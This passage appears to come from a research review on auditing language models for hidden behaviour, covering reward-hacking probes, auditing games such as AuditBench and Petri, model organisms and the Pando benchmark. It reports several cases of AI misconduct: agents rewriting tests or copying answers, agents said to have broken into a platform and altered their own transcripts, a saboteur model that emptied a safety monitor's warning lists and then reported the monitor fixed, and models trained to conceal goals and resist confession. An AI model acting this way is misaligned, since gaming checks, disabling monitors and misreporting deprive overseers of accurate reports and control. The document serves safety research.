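This is weaker evidence against long-range forecasts than it seems. The two histories differ in length and structure as well as in the plan, so some of the initial contrast may not come from the plan's content. The replayed history also includes what the agent wrote after making the plan, which may repeat parts of the plan and make the two versions more alike. The pattern isn't general either, since the contrast grew over time to about 0.13 in a small exploratory test with the reasoning model Qwen3.

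Mehta and Datta also looked for a link between the contrast and behaviour in 31 runs in which the agent strayed from its plan. The contrast fell below 0.05 before the first deviation in 74% of them, and the average lead across all 31 was 4.45 steps. But the contrast drops quickly in Llama, so it will often fall before a deviation whether or not the two are linked. To use the drop as a warning, an overseer would need to know how often the contrast falls just as low when the agent keeps to its plan, and would have to run the model twice at every step.

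### Reward hacking during the act and before it

Reward hacking means earning a reward or passing a test without doing the intended task. A coding agent might alter the tests, or look up the expected output and return it. Training on such successes teaches a model to repeat them, so developers would like to stop a run before it starts to cheat, or at least as soon as it does.

*Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, presents probes for this purpose. On three common benchmarks for agents, the company found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of the runs by Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, three of the most capable open models. Its examples include copying a solution from memory after being told to solve the problem independently, recognising an evaluation, and reasoning about hidden tests. The last two are not cheating in themselves,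 so the rates may depend a good deal on what counts as reward hacking.

The researchers looked for an internal signal by computing the difference between average activations on simple invented code examples. They then looked for the ordinary web texts that activate the resulting direction most strongly. One was about computer makers who design machines to do well on a speed test, and another was about an image-translation program that hid information in its output to cheat. This is good evidence that the direction represents something like gaming a measure, and not just a quirk of the code examples. It is weaker evidence for the title's claim that models "know" they are cheating, because the direction would also activate when a model processes or writes text about gaming a test without gaming one itself.

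Goodfire reports that the probes catch hacks a language model reading the chain of thought misses, and work well beyond their training data. As with lie detectors, the probes' practical value depends on the false-alarm rate and on how common the behaviour is. A probe that works well on these benchmarks, where at least half the runs contain a hack, could be nearly useless as an alarm for a model that seldom cheats.

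The company also cites transcript tampering, which the text-only argument doesn't cover, as a reason to monitor activations. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, to find out how to cheat on an evaluation, and some tried to alter their own transcripts. Activations depend on the text the model processed, so they can contain information missing from an altered transcript, provided the agent can't also tamper with the monitor.

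All of this evidence concerns detecting reward hacking as it happens. A probe that fires while the agent is rewriting a test can be early enough to pause the run, but it hasn't predicted the rewrite. To show prediction, researchers would have to mark the first token at which the agent mentions or begins the shortcut, and score the probe only on activations from before that point. They would also need matching points in runs without reward hacking, and a baseline in which a language model reads each transcript up to the same token. Without the cut-off, a probe can score well by recognising a cheat already in the transcript. Even with it, the probe may only have recognised that the task was impossible or the tests were badly protected, which someone reading the transcript might notice too.

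The choice of labels can make the result even harder to interpret. *hacktrace* (2026) also monitors reward hacking while a model writes code. It contrasts its method with earlier work that labeled each run by the version of the model that produced it, either the one trained to hack or the control. A probe trained on those labels could succeed by telling the two versions apart, even on runs where neither cheats. *hacktrace* takes all its runs from one coding model, labels each by what the model did, and separates attempted shortcuts from successful ones. An overseer would want the attempts flagged too, since a failed attempt still shows what the model was trying to do.

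The evidence for predicting behavior in advance is better over a whole training run. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tests a model at regular intervals during training for three precursors of reward hacking. Its "direct probes" appear to be test prompts that elicit the precursors, not classifiers on activations. The resulting score passed 0.35 near training step 124, about 40 steps before the rate of hacking reached a sustained 25% near step 164. Among versions of the model that still hacked rarely, a higher score predicted more hacking later and an earlier start, so the score provides information that the current hacking rate does not. The 40-step warning depends on the choice of both thresholds, and another training run could give a shorter warning or none. If the score comes from the model's answers alone, it is a black-box baseline that any activation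 probe for future reward hacking would have to beat.

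## Auditing games: finding behaviour hidden in a model

A probe for lying or reward hacking is built to detect something a researcher has named in advance, but someone auditing a new model usually doesn't know what might be wrong with it. Auditing games test whether tools help with this harder task. One team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and another team has to find it with a given set of tools, without being told what it is. The first team knows the answer, so it can check every conclusion the auditors reach. It can also measure how much a tool helps by giving it to only some of them.

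### From human teams to automated investigators

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game with human players. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate a reply. They trained their model to seek high scores from reward models, even when the scores don't reflect what people want, and to keep this objective secret. Three of the four teams discovered the objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

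Auditing games with human auditors are hard to repeat. Auditors who have learned the answer can't play the same game again, they differ in skill, and there are too few experts for reliable statistics. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes a replacement for them, a language-model agent that investigates the target model on its own. It can chat with the target, analyse the target's training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, an interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that the target recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by testing the target.

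On the game the human teams had played, a single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time. It often fixed on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Just four independent runs would include at least one success 43% of the time ($1 - 0.87^4 \approx 0.43$), so the agents probably made similar mistakes, or the combining agent didn't always recognise the right answer. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning. But it had developed the agent on this game, so the results may not carry over to other games.

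*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a later game that was closer to a real audit. The targets were five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with added knowledge of Anthropic's internal work. Three had learned to sabotage that work, and two were harmless. An automated agent called Petri put each model through about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher then had two hours to judge the models from the results, and classified all five correctly. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a crashing safety monitor. It emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs for deception and self-preservation, then reported that the monitor was fixed.

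Without the researcher, the automated audit exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but the overall summaries and average scores obscured this evidence, partly because the harmless models also misbehaved in various ways. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so a good audit should have caught them. Still, the game tested whether an auditor would wrongly accuse a harmless model, which many other auditing games don't do.

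### AuditBench

A game with one or a few target models may reveal more about those models than about the tools. *AuditBench* allows a broader comparison, with 56 models that cover 14 behaviours. All of them play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular settings. For example, one model hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when it believes it is generating training data.

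Sheshadri and colleagues first trained each target on either conversations or documents, then trained it not to confess. For the second stage, they used either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the rewritten replies or Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also trains the model away from the original confessions. Before this stage, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9%. Sheshadri and colleagues report that KTO reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

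The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. In all 13 configurations it can chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and in 12 of them it also gets one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeds if another model judges any of them correct. Each target is investigated 16 times in each configuration, for a total of 11,648 investigations. The scoring is lenient, because the investigator is told that there is something to find and wrong guesses aren't penalised. The scores therefore don't show how often it would flag a harmless model.

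Three of the black-box tools change how the investigator draws text from the target:

- Prefilling lets it write the opening words of the target's reply, such as "My hidden goal is".
- User sampling has the target write the user's next message, where its training in secrecy may not apply.
- Text completion gives the target raw text to continue, with no chat format.

Each also comes in a scaffolded version, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and the investigator gets all the results. A seventh black-box tool supplies summaries and transcripts of 50 Petri conversations. The five white-box tools are SAE features, the logit lens, an activation oracle and two kinds of steering. One steering vector pushes the target towards honesty, and the other towards the state produced by a prefill meant to elicit a confession.

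| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None (the default) | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, and none of them helped without scaffolding. Part of the scaffolded tools' advantage may just come from showing the investigator more of the target's responses. The 25,000-token limit covers only what the investigator writes, while one scaffolded call can return a hundred responses. A fairer comparison would give the default investigator an equally large number of ordinary replies.

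A tool can lower the average score across models and still help with particular ones. Petri lowered the overall score, but the investigator using it identified the model that defers to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 by default. For the model that withholds information to protect animals, it succeeded in 37 runs with Petri and 60 by default. An auditor who could use both methods might do better than with either alone.

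How much white-box tools helped depended heavily on how the target had been trained. On models trained on documents and then given SFT against confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the corresponding models trained on conversations, the rate was about 34% with or without the tools. On KTO models, white-box tools did worse than the default, by 3.5 percentage points for models trained on documents and 3.8 for those trained on conversations. Activation oracles and prefill-based steering were the best of the five, each beating the default on 8 of the 14 behaviours. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on average for any type of target.

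The success of scaffolded text completion also depended on how the models were trained. It found 86.6% of the behaviours in models trained on documents with SFT and 82.6% in those trained on documents with KTO, probably because continuing raw text resembles their training. On models trained on conversations with KTO, the hardest targets, no tool beat the default by more than 2.1 points, and 9 of the 12 did worse. Nobody knows which of these four types most resembles a future model with a real hidden goal. A developer would have concluded that interpretability tools help after testing only on the first type, but that they make auditing harder after testing only on the last.

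### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator, for example by asking a judge that knew the hidden behaviour whether a tool's output contained strong evidence of it. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to help the investigator. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Investigators often underuse good tools or use them badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When the agent could prefill the target's response, it often supplied opening words that the target would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helps because the helper model finds varied and unusual prompts for the agent.

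Noisy output can also draw investigators away from better methods. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as default agents. Half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which default agents almost never raised. Honesty steering did more damage because the steered targets often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agents pursued these false leads. This is a serious problem for a tool meant to reveal what a model is hiding, because investigators can't tell from the text whether a confession is true.

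Investigators may fail to form the right hypothesis even when they have the evidence for it. When a coding problem is impossible, one target writes code that returns the expected answers to known tests, then presents this as a complete solution. The SAE tool returned features such as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". These are clearly relevant to someone who knows the answer, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and coding. They could have given the target an impossible problem with its test cases and read the code. Agents can also misinterpret black-box evidence. Petri's summaries of a model that becomes more cheerful during a conversation described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

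The gap depends on the investigator as well as the tool. A more capable investigator might have tried the impossible problem, so the low scores for SAEs don't prove that their output was worthless. But the scores do show that tool builders can't assume a tool will help an auditor just because it finds many relevant features.

### From tool output to verdict

The SAE tool did help in one group of investigations. The target model expresses scepticism about regulating AI, but only when discussing specific legislation. It learned this behaviour from training documents and then underwent supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to stop it from confessing. With chat alone, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, because it rarely happened to ask about legislation. With SAE features, it found the behaviour in 8 runs.

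The tool first ran the target on 50 general questions and recorded the 50 most active features for each token at layer 50. This was too much to read, so a language model removed features about grammar and formatting and discarded tokens whose remaining features had no common theme. The features left included ones for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems. These led the investigator to question the target about AI policy, and it found that the target opposed regulation of AI but not regulation in other areas. It then listed this bias among its ten guesses, and the judge accepted it.

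The SAE suggested the topic, and the investigator then gathered evidence for the verdict through ordinary questioning. This is a sensible way to use a noisy tool, because the investigator could check the suggestion before relying on it. Activation oracles did even better here, leading to the right answer in 14 of 16 runs, and scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each did so in 15. Features about regulation were active even on general questions, which is a little suspicious because the target shows the behaviour only in a narrow setting. The SAE may have detected traces of the 40,000 documents the target had trained on.

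Another target always praises the work of Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally. The default agent rarely found this behaviour, and the only tool that helped was a black-box one, scaffolded user sampling. With this tool, the target wrote messages in the voice of users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This prompted the investigator to compare how the target treated people from different companies, and it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

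### Where white-box tools helped

Auditing is easier when the auditor knows what kind of secret to look for. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built three games of this kind. In the first, the target model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. In the second, it follows an encoded instruction, such as to reply in Polish, but refuses to decode it. In the third, it has information about the user's gender but denies having it. A small language model had to guess the secret from a single exchange, with or without the output of a tool.

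When the exchange was an ordinary conversation, the logit lens and SAE features improved the guesses in most settings. The researchers also ran the tools on the original models, before they were trained to keep secrets. This didn't help, except slightly with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. The information therefore came mainly from what the targets had learned. Lists of tokens worked better than descriptions of SAE features, which is unsurprising when the secret is a single word or one of two genders.

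When the user demanded the secret directly, white-box tools still helped with the encoded instruction and the user's gender, but prefilling methods did much better, succeeding more than 90% of the time. Nearly every method failed on the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse such a demand without retrieving the secret, so its activations often contain no trace of it at that moment. An auditor who wants to read a secret from activations should therefore give the model a task that requires the secret instead of asking for it.

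In an Anthropic experiment, an NLA helped an automated auditor find a hidden objective. This result is also encouraging, but it doesn't show how an NLA would compare with scaffolded black-box tools across varied targets.

The largest advantage for a white-box method comes from comparing a model with its earlier self. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran a fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 random web texts. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations at the middle layer:

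$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big( h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{original}}_j(x_i) \big)$$

The texts $x_i$ are unrelated to the fine-tuning. The researchers converted $\bar{\delta}_j$ into a list of tokens and used it as a steering vector while the fine-tuned model answered 20 ordinary requests. One model had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. The tokens for its $\bar{\delta}_j$ included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the steered model included cats in a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

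An agent based on GPT-5 received these results and could send five prompts to both models. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 model organisms, and for 82% when it sent no prompts. An agent without the activation results did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. This black-box agent was limited to ordinary chat, and the gap might have been much smaller if it had used scaffolded prefilling or text completion. Still, the method finds information that casual questioning misses. It could be useful for checking a fine-tuned model from an outside supplier, provided the auditor also has the original model.

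### Are the test models too easy to read?

The success of activation differences also strengthens the main objection to auditing games, which is that tools may succeed by detecting traces of narrow training that ordinary training would not leave. Minder and colleagues found that ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or nothing to detect. Narrow training left such clear traces that the agent could still identify it when the comparison model had never had chat training, and the difference therefore also included everything chat training had changed.

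They attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced each fine-tuned model's activation along $\bar{\delta}_j$ with the original model's. The fine-tuned models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning texts. Two of the three also became better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect if the trace were a bias towards the training subject.

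The problem has inflated at least one result. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and gender models without any unrelated conversations, and white-box tools did unrealistically well on the secret word. For the final version, they added ten times as much unrelated data, and the tools' advantage on direct questions about the word largely disappeared.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested the objection more broadly. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. For each quirk they used seven training methods, including training on documents, training on example conversations, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse replies. They adjusted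 the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Otherwise, a tool might do better on one model because that model's quirk was stronger.

Even with this adjustment, the tools' success varied widely between training methods, and no ranking of the methods held for all quirks, tools and base models. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference in the one family tested, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the variation. The most realistic method, which worked the quirk into the preference data from the model's original training, usually produced some of the hardest models to read.

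A method that takes less compute made the quirks at least as hard to find. It trains a fresh model of a different type, the "student", on the replies of a model that already has the quirk. Activation oracles led to the right answer for 41.1% of the original organisms but only 16.3% of the students, and 5.6% of the students of DPO-trained models. This is probably because the student learns from the original model's normal way of writing and never sees the odd documents or conversations that leave a trace. These results are strong evidence that a tool's score on standard organisms can greatly overstate how well it finds hidden behaviour, though the models had only about a billion parameters and the quirks were harmless.

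Narrow training can also make a model harder to read. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) checked whether organisms still behave like normal models apart from the planted behaviour. The *Pando* models often did not. A judge could tell their reasoning on maths problems from the original model's about three times in four, and their chat quality had dropped by 14%. Retraining 80 of them with DPO repaired much of this damage. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more the logit lens tended to improve at revealing its rule. Among 19 of the submarine, food and cake models, the logit lens also worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge.

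The builders of an organism can easily overlook such damage. Sheshadri and colleagues discovered that many of their KTO models sometimes continued past the end of a reply and wrote the user's next message. This happened because about 11% of the KTO training examples had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

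Wang and colleagues then built 163 organisms with a medical bias, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis whenever the patient is a woman. This time the link between quality and readability depended on the bias. The Jacobian lens revealed more in race-biased organisms with better medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49), but less in gender-biased organisms with better chat quality (−0.40). So no simple correction would turn a score on damaged organisms into a score on realistic ones. These are only correlations, and something else about the training could explain them.

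The three studies disagree about the remedy. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated text as possible into the training data. In their tests, even one part unrelated text to ten parts fine-tuning text reduced the traces considerably, and with equal parts the agent no longer reliably found even the subject. Szablewski and colleagues also mixed in equal parts, but in eight comparisons with activation oracles, readability fell in two, rose in two and stayed about the same in four. Unlike Minder and colleagues, they kept the strength of the quirk constant. In the earlier tests, mixing had also weakened the implanted beliefs, especially in Llama, which may explain part of the reduction in traces.

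Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data unless there is a specific need. In their medical models it left traces of its own, such as bullet lists in 11.1% of reasoning texts, compared with 1.5% for the original model. There was also no problem for it to solve, because their models' activations hardly revealed the bias on unrelated text in the first place. They recommend DPO, followed by moving the weights part of the way back towards the original model:

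$$W = (1 - q)\, W_{\text{original}} + q\, W_{\text{trained}}$$

For one model that favoured aggressive treatment for young patients, setting $q = 0.8$ kept the bias at full strength and restored some of the lost medical accuracy. At 0.6 and below, the bias became too weak. Adjusting $q$ seems a better first step than mixing, since it needs no new data and a researcher can check each value. But a model that scores well on realism tests may still differ from a naturally misaligned one in ways nobody has thought to measure.

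### The case for imperfect test models

Auditing games are still the only way to count how often an auditor finds a real hidden behaviour and how often a tool does better than questioning the model, because nobody has a full list of the hidden behaviours in a naturally trained model. Minder and colleagues remain optimistic about model organisms, provided researchers make them harder and more realistic.

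As with other proxies, failure is easier to interpret than success, so the poor results for white-box tools on *AuditBench* are more informative than the good ones, although damage to the models may account for some of the failures. The traces can help black-box tools too. Scaffolded text completion did best on models trained on documents, where it could draw out text resembling those documents, and its lead mostly disappeared on the hardest targets. A fairer set of models might lower the scores of both kinds of tool.

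A benchmark should test every tool on organisms from several training methods and report the results separately. *AuditBench* does this with four training combinations. Szablewski and colleagues would add students of DPO-trained models, which take few resources to make and are hard to read, and would match the strength of the behaviour across all versions. They also found that tools did best when they could compare the target with a reference model. Auditors have no suitable reference for many of the most advanced models, so a benchmark should also score tools without one.

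## Predicting the decisions of models with a planted rule

In most auditing games, the investigator wins by describing the hidden behaviour well enough to satisfy a judge. Zhong and colleagues' *Pando* benchmark, released in April 2026, is stricter because the investigator has to predict a model's decisions on new inputs, and each prediction is either right or wrong.

### How the benchmark works

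Each input describes a case in ten named fields, five with two possible values and five numeric. Each model makes one of three yes-or-no decisions: whether to buy a car, watch a film or violate a safety policy. For each model, the researchers draw a random decision tree with a depth of one to four. In a tree of depth three, every path checks the same three fields before ending in "yes" or "no". The researchers fine-tune Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, on 100,000 cases whose answers follow the tree. They keep the model only if it follows the tree on more than 95% of a validation set. The rule never appears in the prompt, so a tool can't succeed by finding it there.

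*Pando* also controls how the models explain their answers. A third of them learn to follow each answer with a true explanation, and a third learn to give only the answer. The rest learn to follow the correct answer with a false explanation, taken from a second tree with entirely different fields. There are 720 models in all, 20 for each combination of decision, depth and type of explanation.

The predictor gets ten random inputs with the target model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool on those inputs. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 writes down the rule it infers, and GPT-4.1 applies this rule to 90 further inputs. Guessing would be right about half the time. Every tool gets the same ten inputs, which controls for the elicitation confounder. In prefilling, the main black-box method, the researchers begin the target model's reply with its own answer and the word "because", let it write ten more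 tokens, and pass these to the predictor.

### One decision in detail

The worked example uses the rule mentioned earlier, under which the model violates the policy only when oversight is low, logging is off and estimated risk is above 70. The input describes a deployed system on turn 12 of a conversation, five minutes after the last request. The user is unauthorised and has a trust score of 22 out of 100. The request scores 85 for complexity and 90 for risk. Tools are enabled, oversight is low and logging is off, and the model answers "yes".

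A truthful explanation would list low oversight, missing logs and high risk. The misleading model's explanation instead lists an unauthorised user, complexity above 80 and a trust score below 50. These are all true of the input, so this one exchange doesn't show that the explanation is false. The error appears when only the user is changed to authorised, because the explanation then implies "no" but the model still answers "yes". The rule is only an illustration and would give "yes" on about 7% of random inputs, while the benchmark's real trees give "yes" on 40% to 60%.

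A gradient method measures how sensitive the decision is to each field. If $\Delta(x)$ is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", and $e_t$ is the list of numbers that represents token $t$ at the input, the score of field $f$ is

$$s_f(x) = \sum_{t \in f} \left\lVert \frac{\partial \Delta(x)}{\partial e_t} \right\rVert_2$$

where the sum covers the tokens that state the field. Ideally, oversight, logging and risk would get high scores, and the user's authorisation a low one. Relevance patching uses the same sum but replaces the ordinary gradient with its stricter backward pass. Its rules come from earlier methods for explaining a network's output, and many of them keep the total relevance constant from layer to layer, so that none gets lost or added on the way. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had already found that relevance patching beats plain gradients on Gemma 2 2B, the model used here.

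In practice, a predictor that relies on relevance patching scores from a single case could easily pick the wrong field. For a model that bought only used cars, the car's condition scored 7.85 on one input, against 6.82 for its price. Another model bought only cars with low mileage per gallon. On one car it chose to buy, mileage scored 2.5, well below price at 6.5. Averaged over all ten cases, mileage scored highest at 20.7, about twice the score of the next field.

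### Which tools helped

The table shows the percentage of new decisions that the predictor got right. Each column averages 240 models, with a 90% margin of error of about two points.

| Added to the ten cases | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Prefilling | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
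| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Tree search instead of GPT | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Prefilling works best when models explain themselves truthfully. Relevance patching adds 4.7 points when they give no explanation and 3.7 when their explanations are false. SAE features, the logit lens and circuit tracing don't reliably help with any of these three kinds of model. An overseer usually won't know which kind they have, but if all three were equally likely, relevance patching would average 79.3%, prefilling 77.1% and the ten cases alone 74.3%.

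False explanations lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points. They did mislead the predictor somewhat, since it named irrelevant fields from them more often than it would have by chance. Prefilling also drew some information out of models that had never learned to explain themselves. The mileage model, for instance, wrote "no, because the mpg is 35". Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this leak in a post about the benchmark.

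The method in the last row of the table draws 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten cases, and has the rest vote on each new input. It uses nothing from inside the network, yet it beats GPT-5.1 without tools in every column and comes within 0.2 points of relevance patching on the models with false explanations. The comparison slightly favors the tree search, which assumes that the rule is a tree, while GPT-5.1 gets no such hint. Still, the result shows that the ten cases contained more information than GPT-5.1 extracted. Some of the uplift from relevance patching may therefore come from making up for GPT-5.1's poor use of those cases, rather than from information found only in the activations and gradients.

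### Deeper rules and more cases

For the models without explanations, Zhong and colleagues also scored how well the predictor identified the fields in the rule, with 100 as a perfect score. This field score (F1) combines the share of named fields that belong to the rule with the share of the rule's fields that the predictor named.

| Tree depth | Accuracy, no tool | Accuracy, relevance patching | Field score, no tool | Field score, relevance patching |
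|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4 | 96.6 | 92.5 | 98.6 |
| 2 | 83.9 | 90.4 | 75.5 | 90.2 |
| 3 | 64.5 | 70.9 | 44.5 | 67.9 |
| 4 | 57.2 | 60.8 | 34.0 | 56.7 |

At depth one, ten cases are nearly enough on their own. At depth four, relevance patching improves the field score by almost 23 points but accuracy by less than four, because knowing the fields is only part of the job. A tree of depth four has 16 end points, and if they are equally likely, ten random cases reach on average only

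$$16\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{15}{16}\right)^{10}\right) \approx 7.6$$

of them. Even someone who knew every field and threshold in the tree would have to guess the answers at the other end points, and would get roughly three quarters of new decisions right. A tool that only ranks fields can't remove this limit.

The advantage of relevance patching is largest when there are few cases. With three cases instead of ten, the predictor using it scored about ten points higher than the predictor without tools, both for models without explanations and for those with false ones. The gap narrowed as the number of cases rose to 50. An overseer who can easily collect more answers from a model therefore needs the tool less.

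### Which fields are present and which ones matter

To find out why most tools failed, Zhong and colleagues compared the scores that each tool assigned to the five two-valued fields in the 80 car models without explanations. For SAEs, the score was based on how strongly features whose labels mention the field were active. For the logit lens, it was the logit of the field's name. They then measured how much of the variation in these scores they could explain by knowing which field it was, what value it had, and finally whether it belonged to that model's rule:

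$$\Delta R^2_{\text{rule}} = R^2(\text{field, value, in rule}) - R^2(\text{field, value})$$

If a tool gives "condition" a high score in every model, the first step explains most of the variation. If it does so only in models that use the car's condition to decide, the last step explains most of it.

| Tool | Which field | Its value | Whether it is in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3% | 2% | 56% |
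| Gradient attribution | 5% | 2% | 19% |
| Logit lens | 47% | 0.2% | 2% |
| SAE, features most specific to the input | 33% | 2% | 0.2% |
| SAE, features ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0% | 0.1% |

The logit lens and the input-specific SAE features mostly show which fields the prompt contains, and the predictor can already read those. The labels of those SAE features mentioned the car's condition 110 times on average when it played no part in the decision and 123 times when it did. They never mentioned colour, even for models that decided by colour. The labels of the gradient-ranked features hardly mentioned any of the fields. Relevance patching gave mileage an average score of 3.4 when the rule ignored it and 18.1 when the rule used it.

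These scores come directly from the tools, so GPT-5.1 can't have caused the lack of information in the logit lens and SAE readouts. The analysis doesn't cover circuit tracing, whose output the researchers had to cut to about 200,000 tokens to fit into GPT-5.1's context. GPT-5.1 may have missed useful evidence in so much text. The test also suits gradients unusually well, because a field matters in *Pando* if changing it would change the decision, and a gradient estimates almost the same thing for very small changes.

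### An automated search for a better method

Zhong and colleagues also had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, try to improve the predictor. It produced 78 variants in 25.5 hours for about $600. The best one predicted 82.7% of decisions by car models without explanations, compared with 80.7% for relevance patching. Its lead was 1.4 points on the other two decisions and 0.8 points on models with false explanations, mostly within the margin of error. Field scores improved more, by two to five points.

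The search started from prefilling and gradients and switched to relevance patching within five minutes. Most of the later improvements made better use of the same evidence. For example, the agent wrote a program that listed simple one-field rules and how well each fitted the ten cases, and it told GPT-5.1 to check its rule against every case. The agent also tried SAE features, attention weights and probes, but discarded them because they didn't help. As in the tree search, the predictor gained more from reasoning carefully about the answers than from new kinds of internal data.

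### How far the results carry

The final score depends on GPT-5.1's skill as well as on the tool. In one case from the automated search, a model decided by colour, horsepower and drivetrain, and these three fields had the highest relevance scores. GPT-5.1 still left out horsepower and predicted only 75% of the new decisions correctly. The rules GPT-5.1 proposes also change from run to run. When Wang and colleagues gave it the same ten cases and relevance patching five times for one model of depth three, accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%, and no run found the full rule. An average over 240 models is much steadier, but a single audit could be badly wrong.

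Some of the deeper rules are also easier to predict than their depth suggests. The answers at the end of each path are random, so a tree may check three fields when only one affects the decision. Wang and colleagues found that a single field reproduced the decisions of 10 of 20 car models at depth two and 2 of 20 at depth three. At depth three, the best one-field rule, chosen after seeing all 100 answers, was right 80% of the time on average. Predictors with relevance patching averaged 71% at that depth across the three decisions, so they often missed even a good simple approximation.

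Simple rules can also distort comparisons between models. Nearly every tool seemed to work better on *Pando* models that had kept more of their general abilities, but so did the predictor without a tool, which is given only ten correct answers. Simple rules are easier to guess, and training a model on them does less damage to its general abilities. Once Wang and colleagues accounted for this, the relationship disappeared.

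In their post, Zhong and colleagues advise trusting the negative results more than the positive ones, mainly because each field occupies a few known tokens, which makes it easy to add up gradients by field. A real model might act on something that no single phrase in the prompt states, such as an impression that the situation is staged. Gradients could then point to scattered words without revealing what they have in common. All 720 models are also narrowly trained copies of one two-billion-parameter network, and a larger model's decisions may not follow such clear rules.

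The negative results apply most directly to off-the-shelf tools. The SAEs and circuit-tracing components came from the original Gemma model. The researchers didn't adapt them to the fine-tuned copies because doing so would have been expensive and, they worried, would in effect have given the tools extra examples of the model's decisions. In a separate test, they mixed general text into the fine-tuning, partly to keep the models closer to the original, but this didn't significantly help the SAEs.

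The fixed set of random cases is the most artificial part of the design, because a real auditor would choose what to ask. Starting from the policy example, a tester could change one field at a time and check nine of the ten fields with nine more queries. Raising oversight would change the answer to "no", while authorising the user would leave it at "yes". Deeper trees would need several starting points, because changing a relevant field can lead to another end point with the same answer. Claude Code proposed such experiments during the search, but the rules did not allow new or modified inputs. Relevance patching has therefore beaten only a black-box predictor that could not change inputs, one of the most direct ways to find out which fields matter.

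## Predicting how natural behaviour changes when the prompt changes

Zhong and colleagues planted every rule in *Pando*, so they always knew which explanation was right. Researchers have no known correct explanation to compare against when an ordinary model does something odd, but they can still test a proposed explanation by editing the prompt, rerunning the model and checking whether its behaviour changes as the explanation implies.

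### Explanations as predictions

Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it does, the explanation has led the reader to the right prediction, even though it is wrong about birds. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, use the term counterfactual simulatability for how well an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on altered inputs. The idea goes back at least to a 2017 paper by Doshi-Velez and Kim, but Chen and colleagues were the first to apply it to free-text explanations.

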